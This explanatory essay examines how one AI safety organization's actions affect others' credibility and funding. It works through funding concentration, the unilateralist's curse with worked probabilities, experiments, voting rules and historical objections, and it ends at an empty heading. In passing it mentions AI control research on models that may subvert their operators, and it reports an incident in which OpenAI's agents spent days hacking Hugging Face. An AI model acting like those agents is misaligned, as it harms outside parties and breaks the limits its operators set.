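# How One AI Safety Organization's Actions Affect the Credibility and Funding of Others

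## The organizations, their audiences and what they share

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. The organizations that do this work are legally separate, and each has its own leadership and decides for itself when to speak publicly. But many of them rely on the same few donors and hire people who trained together, and outsiders often describe them as a single group. A report, a protest or a scandal at one organization can therefore affect the credibility and funding of the others.

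Research nonprofits study how AI systems fail and how to make them safer. Redwood Research works on "AI control", methods for getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its operators, and FAR.AI does technical research and works to bring people into the field. Model evaluators test what particular systems can do. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of software tasks that AI agents can finish, while the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models before release. Policy groups such as the Institute for Law & AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, draft rules and argue for them. Protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI hold demonstrations to demand a halt to AI development. The main funders include Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which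 began as a way to distribute Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money.

The list also includes companies, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, that build the systems the other organizations worry about and present themselves as taking the danger seriously. Their inclusion is contentious. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complained that some people in the field still sort AI companies into good and bad ones, although all of them are in the same race. The categories also overlap. BlueDot Impact began by running courses and now makes grants, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, has become a funder of safety work.

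### Who is listening

The public can give attention, votes, volunteers and small donations. Wiblin (2026) wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that most Americans, Europeans and Australians already believe AI is being developed dangerously fast, but that few yet consider it one of their main concerns. Wiblin, who works at the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, thinks politicians fear public opinion enough that governments would respond if the public's priorities changed.

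Lawmakers and their staff can pass laws, pay for testing bodies, or agree to a meeting. They can also withdraw their support. The Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's October 2023 executive order on AI, and Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has warned that political support for the UK's AI Security Institute is weakening too. Lawmakers also face campaign spending from both sides. Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from AI investors and executives, set out in 2025 to discourage regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the committee took in no new donations in the quarter before the midterm elections, while committees favoring AI safety had become a major source of funds.

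Donors control salaries and computing budgets, and they can change their judgments quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced recommended grants on September 30, 2026 and withdrew one of them three days later because the recipient had made public statements that the fund found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". This account comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders from a platform that also makes grants.

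Potential recruits can decline to join an organization, and the good ones have other offers. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) described competing for staff with AI companies where the same people could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work. A nonprofit that cannot match that pay has to offer something else, and its reputation is a large part of what it can offer.

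Finally, AI companies are an audience for safety organizations as well as a subject of their work. They decide whether an outside evaluator can access a model before release, how much computing power their own safety researchers get, and whether to adopt a method that a nonprofit invented. An institute that depends on access has reason to care what the companies think of it, and perhaps of its allies.

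### Unilateral action and three kinds of effect

A *unilateral action* is a public act that one organization can take without the agreement of others it affects. The term is neutral, and covers research reports, endorsements of bills and signatures on open letters as well as blockades. It also covers cases where many organizations each take small actions separately. According to Founders Pledge, when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos, dozens of safety and governance organizations each had to follow events, decide whether to respond and write a response alone. The results included duplicated work, missed opportunities and conflicting public messages.

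A *reputational spillover* is a change in one organization's reputation or funding caused by another's actions. It can help or harm. A respected report, for example, may improve the standing of groups that had no part in it. Organizations can also gain or lose support together for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct, and those changes are not spillovers. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of the field's main donors depend heavily on AI. If AI shares crashed, dozens of nonprofits might lose income in the same month for that reason alone.

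People arguing about whether a public act "helped" or "hurt" AI safety often confuse three effects that need separate measures. The act can change attention, meaning how much people think and talk about AI risk. News coverage and survey questions about the most important issue facing the country measure this. The act can also change support for policies, such as mandatory testing or a pause in development, which questions about a specific law measure. Finally, it can change the standing or income of the organization that acted or of another one, which favorability ratings and donation records measure.

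The three can move in different directions. Insulate Britain, a climate group, blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, told Transformer that the public disliked the tactic but that the protests drew much more attention to insulation as an issue. Insulate Britain declared that its direct action had failed, while more moderate groups made progress and policy changed. On this account, attention rose, the protesters' own standing fell, and other organizations benefited. Rogers's reading is one interpretation, since policy can change for many reasons.

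### How a reputation can travel

Money is the easiest link to measure. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) put that fund's 2025 round at $34.92 million, about a tenth of Coefficient's total for that year.

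Manifund's figures, in millions of dollars, cover more of the field:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |

Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and 54% of what Manifund expects for 2026. These shares are rough because Manifund calls many of its figures best guesses, and some dollars are counted twice when funders give to one another. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million because it includes all of two funds, one of which also supports work outside AI. Using Coefficient's figure lowers its 2025 share to 69%. The list excludes government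 programs and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, so the percentages cover only philanthropy.

Counting funders also makes the money look more dispersed than it is. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2026 Moskovitz also joined Tallinn as a donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supplying $29 million of the $63 million in its main round. A group that lost Coefficient's support and applied to the Fund instead would be seeking money from one of the same donors. The typical large nonprofit has several backers, but they overlap too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's principal supporters.

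Some funders also ask grantees about one another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, both of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among the evaluators who advised Tallinn in 2025. A year later, the company that runs the fund's grant process invited nine organizations to give opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose possible harms were in dispute. The fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) names four of the nine: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The panel has no vote, and the company in effect apologized for earlier describing it as if it had a veto. Still, organizations now have a regular way to tell funders what they think of one another's conduct.

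A connection between two organizations does not prove that one's actions affect the other's credibility or funding. The fund withdrew the grant in October 2026 because of the recipient's own statements, not another organization's. Protest groups also have rather weak financial ties to the rest of the field. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) called grassroots organizations "very underfunded" compared with other parts of the field. The claim is plausible, but Gates had a stake in it as the founder of such a group who was appealing for money.

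Funding also connects the nonprofits to the companies they scrutinize. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Discussing that investigation in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) notes that Redwood runs on a Coefficient grant and that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Some funders try to limit their financial ties to AI companies. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and Coefficient by default donates any equity it acquires in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it funds.

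People also carry reputations between organizations. MATS, a training program that began as a student side project, now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 scholars each. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and Coefficient's chief executive wrote in a letter that MATS alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. Three of Coefficient's longest-serving AI strategists left in 2025, and in the same letter the chief executive named METR and Forethought, another research group, as good places for work like theirs. Michael Belinsky, who ran the AI safety program at Schmidt Sciences, moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. A critic can describe these careers as a web, while an insider will see the same careers as people changing jobs in a small profession.

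Similar names also lead people to mistake one organization for another. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explained that outsiders often confused Open Philanthropy with better-known organizations and assumed it was the same as Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. A small institute with "AI" and "safety" in its name can expect more of this confusion than a funder that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. NPR published a guide to the field's factions, McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026).

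Shared arguments can link groups that have no money or staff in common. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists as endorsers PauseAI, the campaign group ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also makes grants, alongside an actors' union and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Endorsing the same text is a weak but public tie. The writer Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer, argues that building a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters".

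Outsiders can also group AI safety organizations together under the label "effective altruism". Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose followers try to use evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It took shape around 2010, and its followers have concentrated on global poverty, the treatment of farm animals and threats to humanity's survival, notably AI. Much of AI safety's early money and staff came through the movement. Coefficient grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the Long-Term Future Fund, for years a source of small AI safety grants, started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movement's best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. An outsider may apply the label to an institute because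 of one grant, a researcher's former employer or a phrase in a report, even though the institute's staff may never have used it to describe themselves.

### One stunt, seen from three desks

Suppose a dozen members of a protest group glue themselves to the doors of an AI company, and a research institute that tests AI models learns of it from the news. The institute's main donor knows the field well and knows the institute wasn't involved. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient, credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to people working behind the scenes for years, not to "splashy public communications". A donor who shares that view might think no worse of the institute and might value its quiet work more.

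A senator's aide with twenty minutes to prepare a briefing searches for "AI safety" and finds the institute and the protesters on the same page. The aide might postpone the institute's visit until the story is out of the news. Or the aide might notice that the institute wants only mandatory testing, which seems modest compared with the protesters' demand to shut the company down.

The newspaper reader may remember mostly a picture. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounted that AI-generated coverage of a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office showed a dense crowd around a pink-haired woman screaming into a megaphone. Someone who sees such an image might worry more about AI and dislike the protesters, but form no opinion of the institute because they have never heard of it.

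## Why well-meaning groups acting alone may act too often

The stunt at the AI company's doors needed only one willing group. Other groups may have considered the same stunt and rejected it because they expected it to do more harm than good, but their restraint could not prevent it. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the step happens too often, because the actor with the most optimistic view of it decides whether it happens. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

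### The model

Suppose N groups could each stage the same stunt. Its true value, V*, is the sum of its good and bad effects on a goal the groups share, so the stunt is worth staging only if V* is above zero. No group knows V*. Each makes its own estimate, which equals V* plus an error, and the groups' errors are independent of one another. Each group acts if its estimate is above zero, and one group's action is enough to produce the whole effect.

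Now suppose the stunt would do harm, so that V* is negative. A group will rightly hold back unless its error is large enough to lift its estimate above zero, which takes an error bigger than −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is smaller than x. One group then holds back with probability F(−V*). All N groups hold back with that probability multiplied by itself N times, and the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

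P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Each extra group multiplies the chance that they all hold back by a number below one, so P, the chance that at least one acts, keeps rising. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves that P approaches 1 as the number of groups, N, grows. The only exception is a step so harmful that no error anyone could make would hide the harm.

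Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A stunt with V* = −1 then does harm about as large as a typical error in judging it, and a single group would wrongly go ahead 15.9% of the time. The table shows the chance that at least one group would do so for that stunt, a milder one, and a worse one.

| Groups able to act | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
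|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |

Each of the ten groups in the bottom row judges as well as the single group in the top row, but with ten groups there are more chances for one to be badly wrong. With five groups, the average damage is greatest for stunts with a value near −1, which are bad enough to matter but not so bad that every group notices.

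Underestimates do much less harm. If the stunt would do good, with V* = +1, it fails to happen only if every group underestimates its value by more than 1. With five groups, that happens about once in 10,000 cases. The model therefore predicts that groups will act too often and will hardly ever all hold back from something worth doing.

The groups in the model are neither selfish nor biased toward action. If they were optimistic on average, they would take harmful steps even more often. General pessimism would make such steps less common, but if large errors remain possible, then with enough groups one will still overestimate a step's value by enough to take it.

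The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, as Armstrong (2016) noted in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. Suppose many bidders estimate what an oil field is worth. Their average estimate may be about right, but the field goes to the bidder with the highest one. With ten bidders and errors like those above, the highest estimate is on average about 1.5 above the true value. A bidder that overpays loses its own money, though, and may learn from that. A group whose stunt harms its allies might never find out, because the allies bear the harm, for example when a senator's aide postpones a meeting with one of them.

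Bostrom and colleagues offer some historical cases, which illustrate the idea better than they test it. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but the case doesn't show that they had considered it and decided against it. The hydrogen bomb is a closer match, because four governments are thought to have known how it worked and each had kept the secret until staff at *The Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism and published it in 1979. But Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication did harm.

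### How cautious each group should be

A group that knows it is in this situation can partly correct for it without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if no other group acts. In that case, the others have presumably all judged the stunt to be harmful, which is evidence against it. So the group should ask what the stunt is worth *given that its own estimate is the highest*. Experienced bidders do something similar, called bid shading, when they offer less than they think an item is worth.

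Bostrom and colleagues worked out how large the correction should be in one simple case. They assumed that the true values of possible steps follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that errors in judging them have the same spread. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. If two actors could each take the step, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54. With four actors, the threshold is about 1.

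If four groups all adopt the higher bar, the chance that at least one of them stages the stunt with V* = −1 falls from 49.9% to 8.8%. But the chance that none of them stages a stunt with V* = +1 rises from 0.06% to 6.3%, so they miss more good opportunities. To calculate the bar, each group must also know how many others could act, how good ideas of this kind usually are and how accurately everyone judges them. I doubt many nonprofit directors could supply those numbers, and a group that counts three others when there are thirty will set its bar too low.

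Even perfectly rational groups would not escape the problem by thinking alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post that applies the game theory of jury voting to the curse, argues that if every group takes the others' silence as a warning, every group stays silent whatever it believes. Silence is then no longer a warning, so each group has reason to trust its own judgment again. Groups that like the idea can escape this circle by acting only some of the time.

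The post's example has fifteen actors, each of whom judges correctly 75% of the time. If good and bad steps are equally common, an actor with a favorable impression should go ahead only about 15% of the time. At least one actor then takes a harmful step 43% of the time, down from 99% when everyone follows their own impression, and the group misses a good step 18% of the time. The average error rate is about 30%. Letting any one actor decide for all would reduce it to 25%, and a majority vote would reduce it to 1.7%.

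### What people do when they can act alone

The evidence on whether real people make this correction is mixed. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites an experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), in which individual jurors' votes followed the strategic logic of unanimous verdicts fairly well. It also cites a study by Hendricks and colleagues (2003), in which firms at US federal auctions did impressively well at avoiding the winner's curse. Those firms had money at stake and could practice, while an AI safety group deciding whether to denounce a company has fewer chances to learn from similar decisions.

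In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 participants, and ran three supplementary studies with another 847. Some experiments presented scenarios to professionals, including AI researchers, elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers and judges. Others were games that members of the public played for money. In each case, everyone who could force an event on the group had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it.

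The participants usually forced the event too often. They tended to go ahead when their own information made doing so look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. The participants shared a goal, so a conflict of interest cannot explain this.

The fifth experiment was a game with two boxes, one of which held a prize. Baldava describes the rules in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the game. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on box B, in which case everyone gets box B. Each player privately receives a hint about where the prize is and the probability, from 51% to 100%, that the hint is correct. The player has to decide how reliable a hint must be before acting on it.

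If everyone uses the same threshold, the best one rises with the number of players, from about 67% for two to 74% for three, 82% for five and 89% for ten. Baldava approximated the participants' behavior with an average threshold of about 76% in groups of three playing for one cent, and less than one percentage point higher in groups of forty. A threshold of 76% is close to ideal for three players but much too low for ten. Ten players who all used it would open the right box 77% of the time, when they could have done so 89% of the time. Baldava's thresholds are approximations to the data, so their exact sizes deserve little weight, but they suggest that people barely adjust for how many others could act.

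Lewis and colleagues also found a tendency in the opposite direction. People dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and they sometimes decline to force an event that looks desirable. This aversion partly offsets the curse by making people less willing to act alone. In Baldava's approximation, raising the prize from one cent to one dollar raises the threshold for acting by 4.4 points. For three players, the threshold becomes about 80%, which is more cautious than the ideal.

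The offset is usually too weak. According to Lewis and colleagues, it reduces excessive action when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high. In AI safety, this would mean that two or three evaluators with the same alarming test result might hesitate about as much as they should, or even too much. The offset would do much less to prevent an angry public statement that any of fifty organizations could write. This extrapolates from scenarios and small prizes, and real organizations face pressures that the players did not. A bold statement can bring in donations and volunteers, but it can also damage the reputation of whoever makes it. Caviola, a coauthor of the study, lists another 2024 paper on this risk, *Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky*.

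### When one group can block the others

Some projects fail if a single group stays out. Suppose five organizations draft a joint statement that will have influence only if all five sign it. Its true value is +1, and each organization signs if its own estimate is above zero. Each wrongly refuses with probability 15.9%, so the statement fails 57.8% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for the harmful stunt with the signs reversed, so the lowest estimate determines the outcome instead of the highest.

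Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve national interests, but others may come from an honest but unusually pessimistic view of what the resolution would do.

The correction also applies to refusals. An organization inclined to refuse to sign a joint letter should consider that its doubts may be the strongest in the group, and should be more willing to sign than its own estimate suggests. The curse is therefore not a general argument for keeping quiet, because the same organization could be too quick both to publish a report alone and to reject a joint letter.

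### How well reputation fits the model

The model works best for something like a dangerous secret, which any holder can release and nobody can take back. Reputation differs in several ways, some of which make groups more likely to act too often and others less likely.

AI safety groups share donors and training, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose half of the variation in each group's error comes from a source they all share. The chance that at least one of ten groups stages the stunt with V* = −1 then falls from 82%, the figure for independent errors, to about 54%, because the groups are more likely to be right or wrong together.

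Shared errors also make consultation less useful. If ten groups with independent errors averaged their estimates, they would wrongly approve this stunt less than 0.1% of the time. If half the variation in their errors were shared, they would wrongly approve it about 9% of the time. Consulting people who think alike corrects only the mistakes they don't share. A group worried about how a protest will look to Congress might learn more from one former Senate aide than from nine allied nonprofits.

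Another difference is that the value of a statement depends on who makes it. A warning about a model means more from an institute that has tested it than from a group that has never had access. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it, which is reasonable for publishing the design of a bomb but not for such a warning. If only one institute can give the warning, there is only one actor and so no curse, though the institute may still be mistaken.

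For actions that almost anyone can take, differences between groups probably make the problem worse. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about advocacy for AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, points out that the groups with the poorest judgment will act alone most often, and may also carry out their plans badly. Groups that are more willing to take risks will be overrepresented among those that act. People also tend to overrate their own ideas.

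Reputational harm is also easier to undo than the release of a secret, and it builds up gradually. In the model, the first stunt has the full effect and a second adds nothing, but public statements don't usually work that way. The scattered responses to Claude Mythos, for example, were a failure of coordination but not a clear case of the curse, because no single response settled how the public would see the field.

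Finally, the model gives each act a single value, while reputational effects differ between organizations. The same protest might lose a lobbying group a meeting and bring a research institute a donation. Groups could in principle add up these gains and losses, but only if they agree on an ultimate goal. PauseAI wants AI development to stop, while some other organizations want to make it safer as it continues, so they may still disagree about a protest even if they agree on all its likely consequences. In that case, neither side is making the kind of error the model describes, and averaging their views would not bring them closer to a correct answer.

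The curse is therefore most plausible for steps that many like-minded groups could take and that are hard to reverse. The essay on digital minds gives the example of ten organizations deciding whether to push their cause into national party politics now or wait until the science is further along. Each judges such questions correctly 90% of the time. If waiting is better, there is a 65% chance that at least one will go ahead anyway. Once the issue has become partisan, the others cannot easily make it nonpartisan again.

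### When one group gains and the others pay

An organization can also harm its allies without misjudging anything. Suppose a stunt brings the group that stages it new members and donations worth 2 units, but does 1 unit of damage to the credibility of each of four other organizations. The total is −2, so the stunt is bad for the field. But if the group cares only about its own gains and losses, it will go ahead. Economists call this harm to the other four an *externality*, meaning a harm or benefit to someone other than the actor.

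Better information would not stop this group, because it would still gain 2 by acting even if the four others showed it exactly what they stand to lose. The problem can arise even when only one group can act. A group that cared equally about all five organizations would not act, because the total effect is −2. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* treats the curse as a special case of imposing harms on others, but adds that remedies for the curse may fail where the parties do not share goals.

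The remedy for the curse is better judgment before anyone acts. The easiest step is to ask the other groups what they think and why. Outside criticism also helps. In the essay's example, if internal and external critics cut each organization's error rate from 10% to 3%, the chance that all ten avoid the harmful step rises from about 35% to 74%. Requiring a second organization's agreement would also help. At the original 10% error rate, if the ten judge independently, the chance that at least two make the mistake is 26%. When groups cannot consult one another, they can set a higher bar for acting alone. Under the principle of conformity, a general rule from Bostrom and colleagues, groups should become less willing to act alone by just enough to cancel the curse.

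Correcting an externality requires changing what the actor stands to gain or lose. The four other organizations lose 4 between them, so they could offer the group something worth more than 2, such as a share in a joint campaign, and all five would be better off. Such a bargain is hard to arrange, however, because each of the four would prefer that the other three provide the compensation. A donor that supports all five could more simply make its grant conditional on the group's conduct. Large funders therefore have some influence over research institutes but little over protest groups they have never funded. Organizations can also try to make themselves easier to tell apart, so that more of the damage falls on whoever caused it.

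Externalities can also lead to too little action. Suppose a group would lose 1 unit of public sympathy by staging a protest, and four organizations with more moderate positions would each gain 1. The total effect is +3, but a group that considers only its own interests will not stage the protest. Insulate Britain's road blockades may have had effects of this kind, if Rogers's reading of them is right. A donor who wanted more such protests would have to fund them, and penalties for embarrassing one's allies would make such protests rarer.

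An outsider will often struggle to tell whether a group has misjudged the situation or is putting itself first. A group that drops its plan after hearing the others' evidence was probably just mistaken. A group that hears the evidence and goes ahead may be putting itself first, or it may sincerely think the others are wrong. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisory panel can help correct a misjudgment, and the fund's power to withhold money changes the incentives of a group that knowingly puts itself first.

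## When a group should defer to others before acting

The principle of conformity applies when a group is acting for the common good and could take or block a step regardless of what other groups think. The group should become less willing to take or block the step on its own. The change should be large enough that, if every group in the same position made it, they could expect to take neither too many steps nor too few. Bostrom and colleagues leave the method open. Groups can share information, correct their own estimates, or let others decide without changing their own opinion.

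### Three ways to comply

Sharing information helps a great deal when it is possible. If five groups with independent errors pool what they know about the stunt with V* = −1 and act on their average estimate, the stunt happens 1.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% when any of them may act alone. But consultation is slow, and a group may not know who else is considering the same step. Sometimes consulting would also disclose the information in question. Scientists who have made a dangerous virus, for example, cannot ask their whole profession whether to publish the recipe without revealing it. People who have heard the same facts also often still disagree.

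In theory, a group should revise its view when it learns that others disagree. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who start from the same beliefs, and whose conclusions are common knowledge among them, must reach the same conclusion. Real organizations start from different beliefs, so the proof does not directly apply to them. A group can still lower its own estimate of an action's value, as a careful bidder does in an auction, but Bostrom and colleagues expect most people to find the full calculation too hard.

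A group defers when it still believes a step is good but doesn't take it. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would help. If only the tallest of five people could authorize the stunt, it would happen 15.9% of the time, the error rate of one ordinary judge, because the most optimistic of the five would no longer decide. But nobody would accept such a rule, and it would waste what the other four know.

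A more acceptable rule is to follow existing laws and customs where they discourage acting alone. In the early 2000s, some people thought that two published studies could help the makers of biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then made a nonbinding agreement to screen papers for dangerous content and seek outside advice on them. This rule fails where no law or custom covers the case. In international matters, it may only shift the problem to the level of countries, since the most enthusiastic country will permit what others forbid.

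Where no institution exists, the groups able to take a step can create a procedure. They could hold a majority vote, abide by it and press others to do the same, or they could agree to wait. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists halted research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The halt lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines with broad support.

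Groups that cannot communicate can each imagine how they would all vote, and act only if they expect a majority to approve. This works less well if every group overestimates how many others agree with it, but it still restrains a group that knows it is unusually optimistic.

### Who gets a vote

Bostrom and colleagues raise the question of who should vote but don't settle it. The groups able to take the step are the obvious choice because they are usually easy to identify, but they may be unrepresentative. A research institute that thinks protests do harm won't have hired anyone who can organize one, so a vote among groups able to stage a protest would leave out many of those who had already decided against protesting.

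The vote could instead include everyone competent to judge the step, or everyone it affects. If two of three actors favor a step but almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it, the actors' two-to-one vote is a poor reason to go ahead. For a protest at an AI company, those affected would include the institute whose meeting in the Senate might be postponed.

There is also a case for excluding actors from a vote if they won't accept its result. Suppose four of five countries agree to let a vote decide whether to cool the planet artificially. The fifth wants to vote but will do as it likes whatever the result. Letting it vote seems unfair to the four that have given up some of their freedom, and excluding it gives countries a reason to accept the outcome. A protest group would be in the fifth country's position if it wanted a say in an institute's reports but let nobody vote on its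 blockades.

### Why a veto has its own curse

With five groups, a majority approves the harmful stunt only if at least three of them overestimate its value by more than 1. Each does so with probability p = 0.159, so the chance of a wrong decision is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 3.1%

The table shows the results if the groups require more or fewer approvals, both for this stunt and for one that would do an equal amount of good.

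| Approvals needed, out of five | Harmful step goes ahead (V* = −1) | Good step is blocked (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone may act) | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 (anyone may veto) | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Requiring all five groups to agree gives each a veto, so good steps fail as often as the joint statement that needed five signatures, but the groups avoid nearly every harmful step of this size. Unanimity is hard to justify even if most proposals are bad. If harmful proposals outnumbered good ones ten to one, requiring four approvals would produce the fewest mistakes, and unanimity would still produce more mistakes than a simple majority would.

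People who invoke the unilateralist's curse often want to stop somebody else from speaking. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, suspected that calls for censorship on these grounds sometimes protect an interest group's power. An author who publishes a post that others think harmful is acting alone, but so is a reviewer who blocks a post when several people review it before publication and any one of them can veto it. A commenter replied that reviewers can take a vote, which answers the objection to vetoes without abandoning review.

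Davis proposed readers' votes as a different check. On LessWrong, where the post appeared, readers vote contributions up or down, so the majority can penalize an author whose judgment was badly off. But these votes come after publication and, as another commenter noted, cannot undo the harm of publishing someone's home address, though other authors may learn from the penalty. Voters may also know less than the few people who were in a position to act.

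By the same arithmetic, if each of the nine organizations on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisory panel could veto a grant and judged as well as the groups in the model, a grant with V* = +1 would fail 79% of the time. A panel that only gives advice avoids this problem. Vetoes also do less damage when there is a substitute for the blocked step. If one of five organizations refuses to sign a joint letter, the other four can publish their own, which may have less influence but is better than no letter.

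### Objections from history

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the colleagues with access to them presumably thought that a leak would do harm, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, the papers would have stayed secret. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this case and concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries.

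They suggest that a wider electorate, including members of the public, might have approved the leak. That may be true, but it is easier to choose the right electorate once the outcome is known. They also suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, which is plausible but hard to check. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gave a better answer, which is that many of the officials who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers exposed. They and Ellsberg may therefore not have shared a goal, in which case the leak was not an example of the curse.

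The post itself objects more broadly that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends and from the risk of losing funding, promotion or their freedom. It argues that a general principle of conformity would add to this pressure, so people who want to stop an act should argue from the specific harm it would do. The post's examples of admirable unilateralists include Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, but the people they defied did not share their goals. Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands, is a more relevant example because the colleagues who resisted also wanted their patients to live.

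Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse might help by offsetting a bias toward inaction. To see how large this effect could be, suppose we change the model so that all five groups are overcautious, each underestimating the value of every step by 1 on top of its ordinary error. If any group may act alone, they take the harmful step 10.9% of the time and miss the good one 3.1% of the time. If they must have a majority vote to act, they almost never take the harmful step but miss the good one half the time.

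The effect of a vote depends on why people are cautious. A vote spreads the blame, so it might embolden people who hold back for fear of sole responsibility, as some participants did in the experiments by Lewis and colleagues. But if all five groups have misjudged how the public will react to blunt language, a vote will repeat their mistake. Shared errors weaken a vote just as they weaken consultation. If half the variation is shared, a majority of five approves the harmful stunt about 11% of the time instead of 3.1%.

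Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks society already manages the curse in many areas. A chemist whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think worthless, and society benefits from the few that succeed. The curse deserves most attention for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where such protection is missing. Armstrong gave future AI as an example that combines all three.

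Armstrong's argument does not imply that AI safety groups should be especially slow to speak. He was writing about technologies that could do harm directly, while a statement about AI must get past editors, rival experts and opposing lobbyists. These people can correct a false claim, but they are less likely to repair the reputation of an organization that had nothing to do with it, and some of them would not want to.

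### The case for candor

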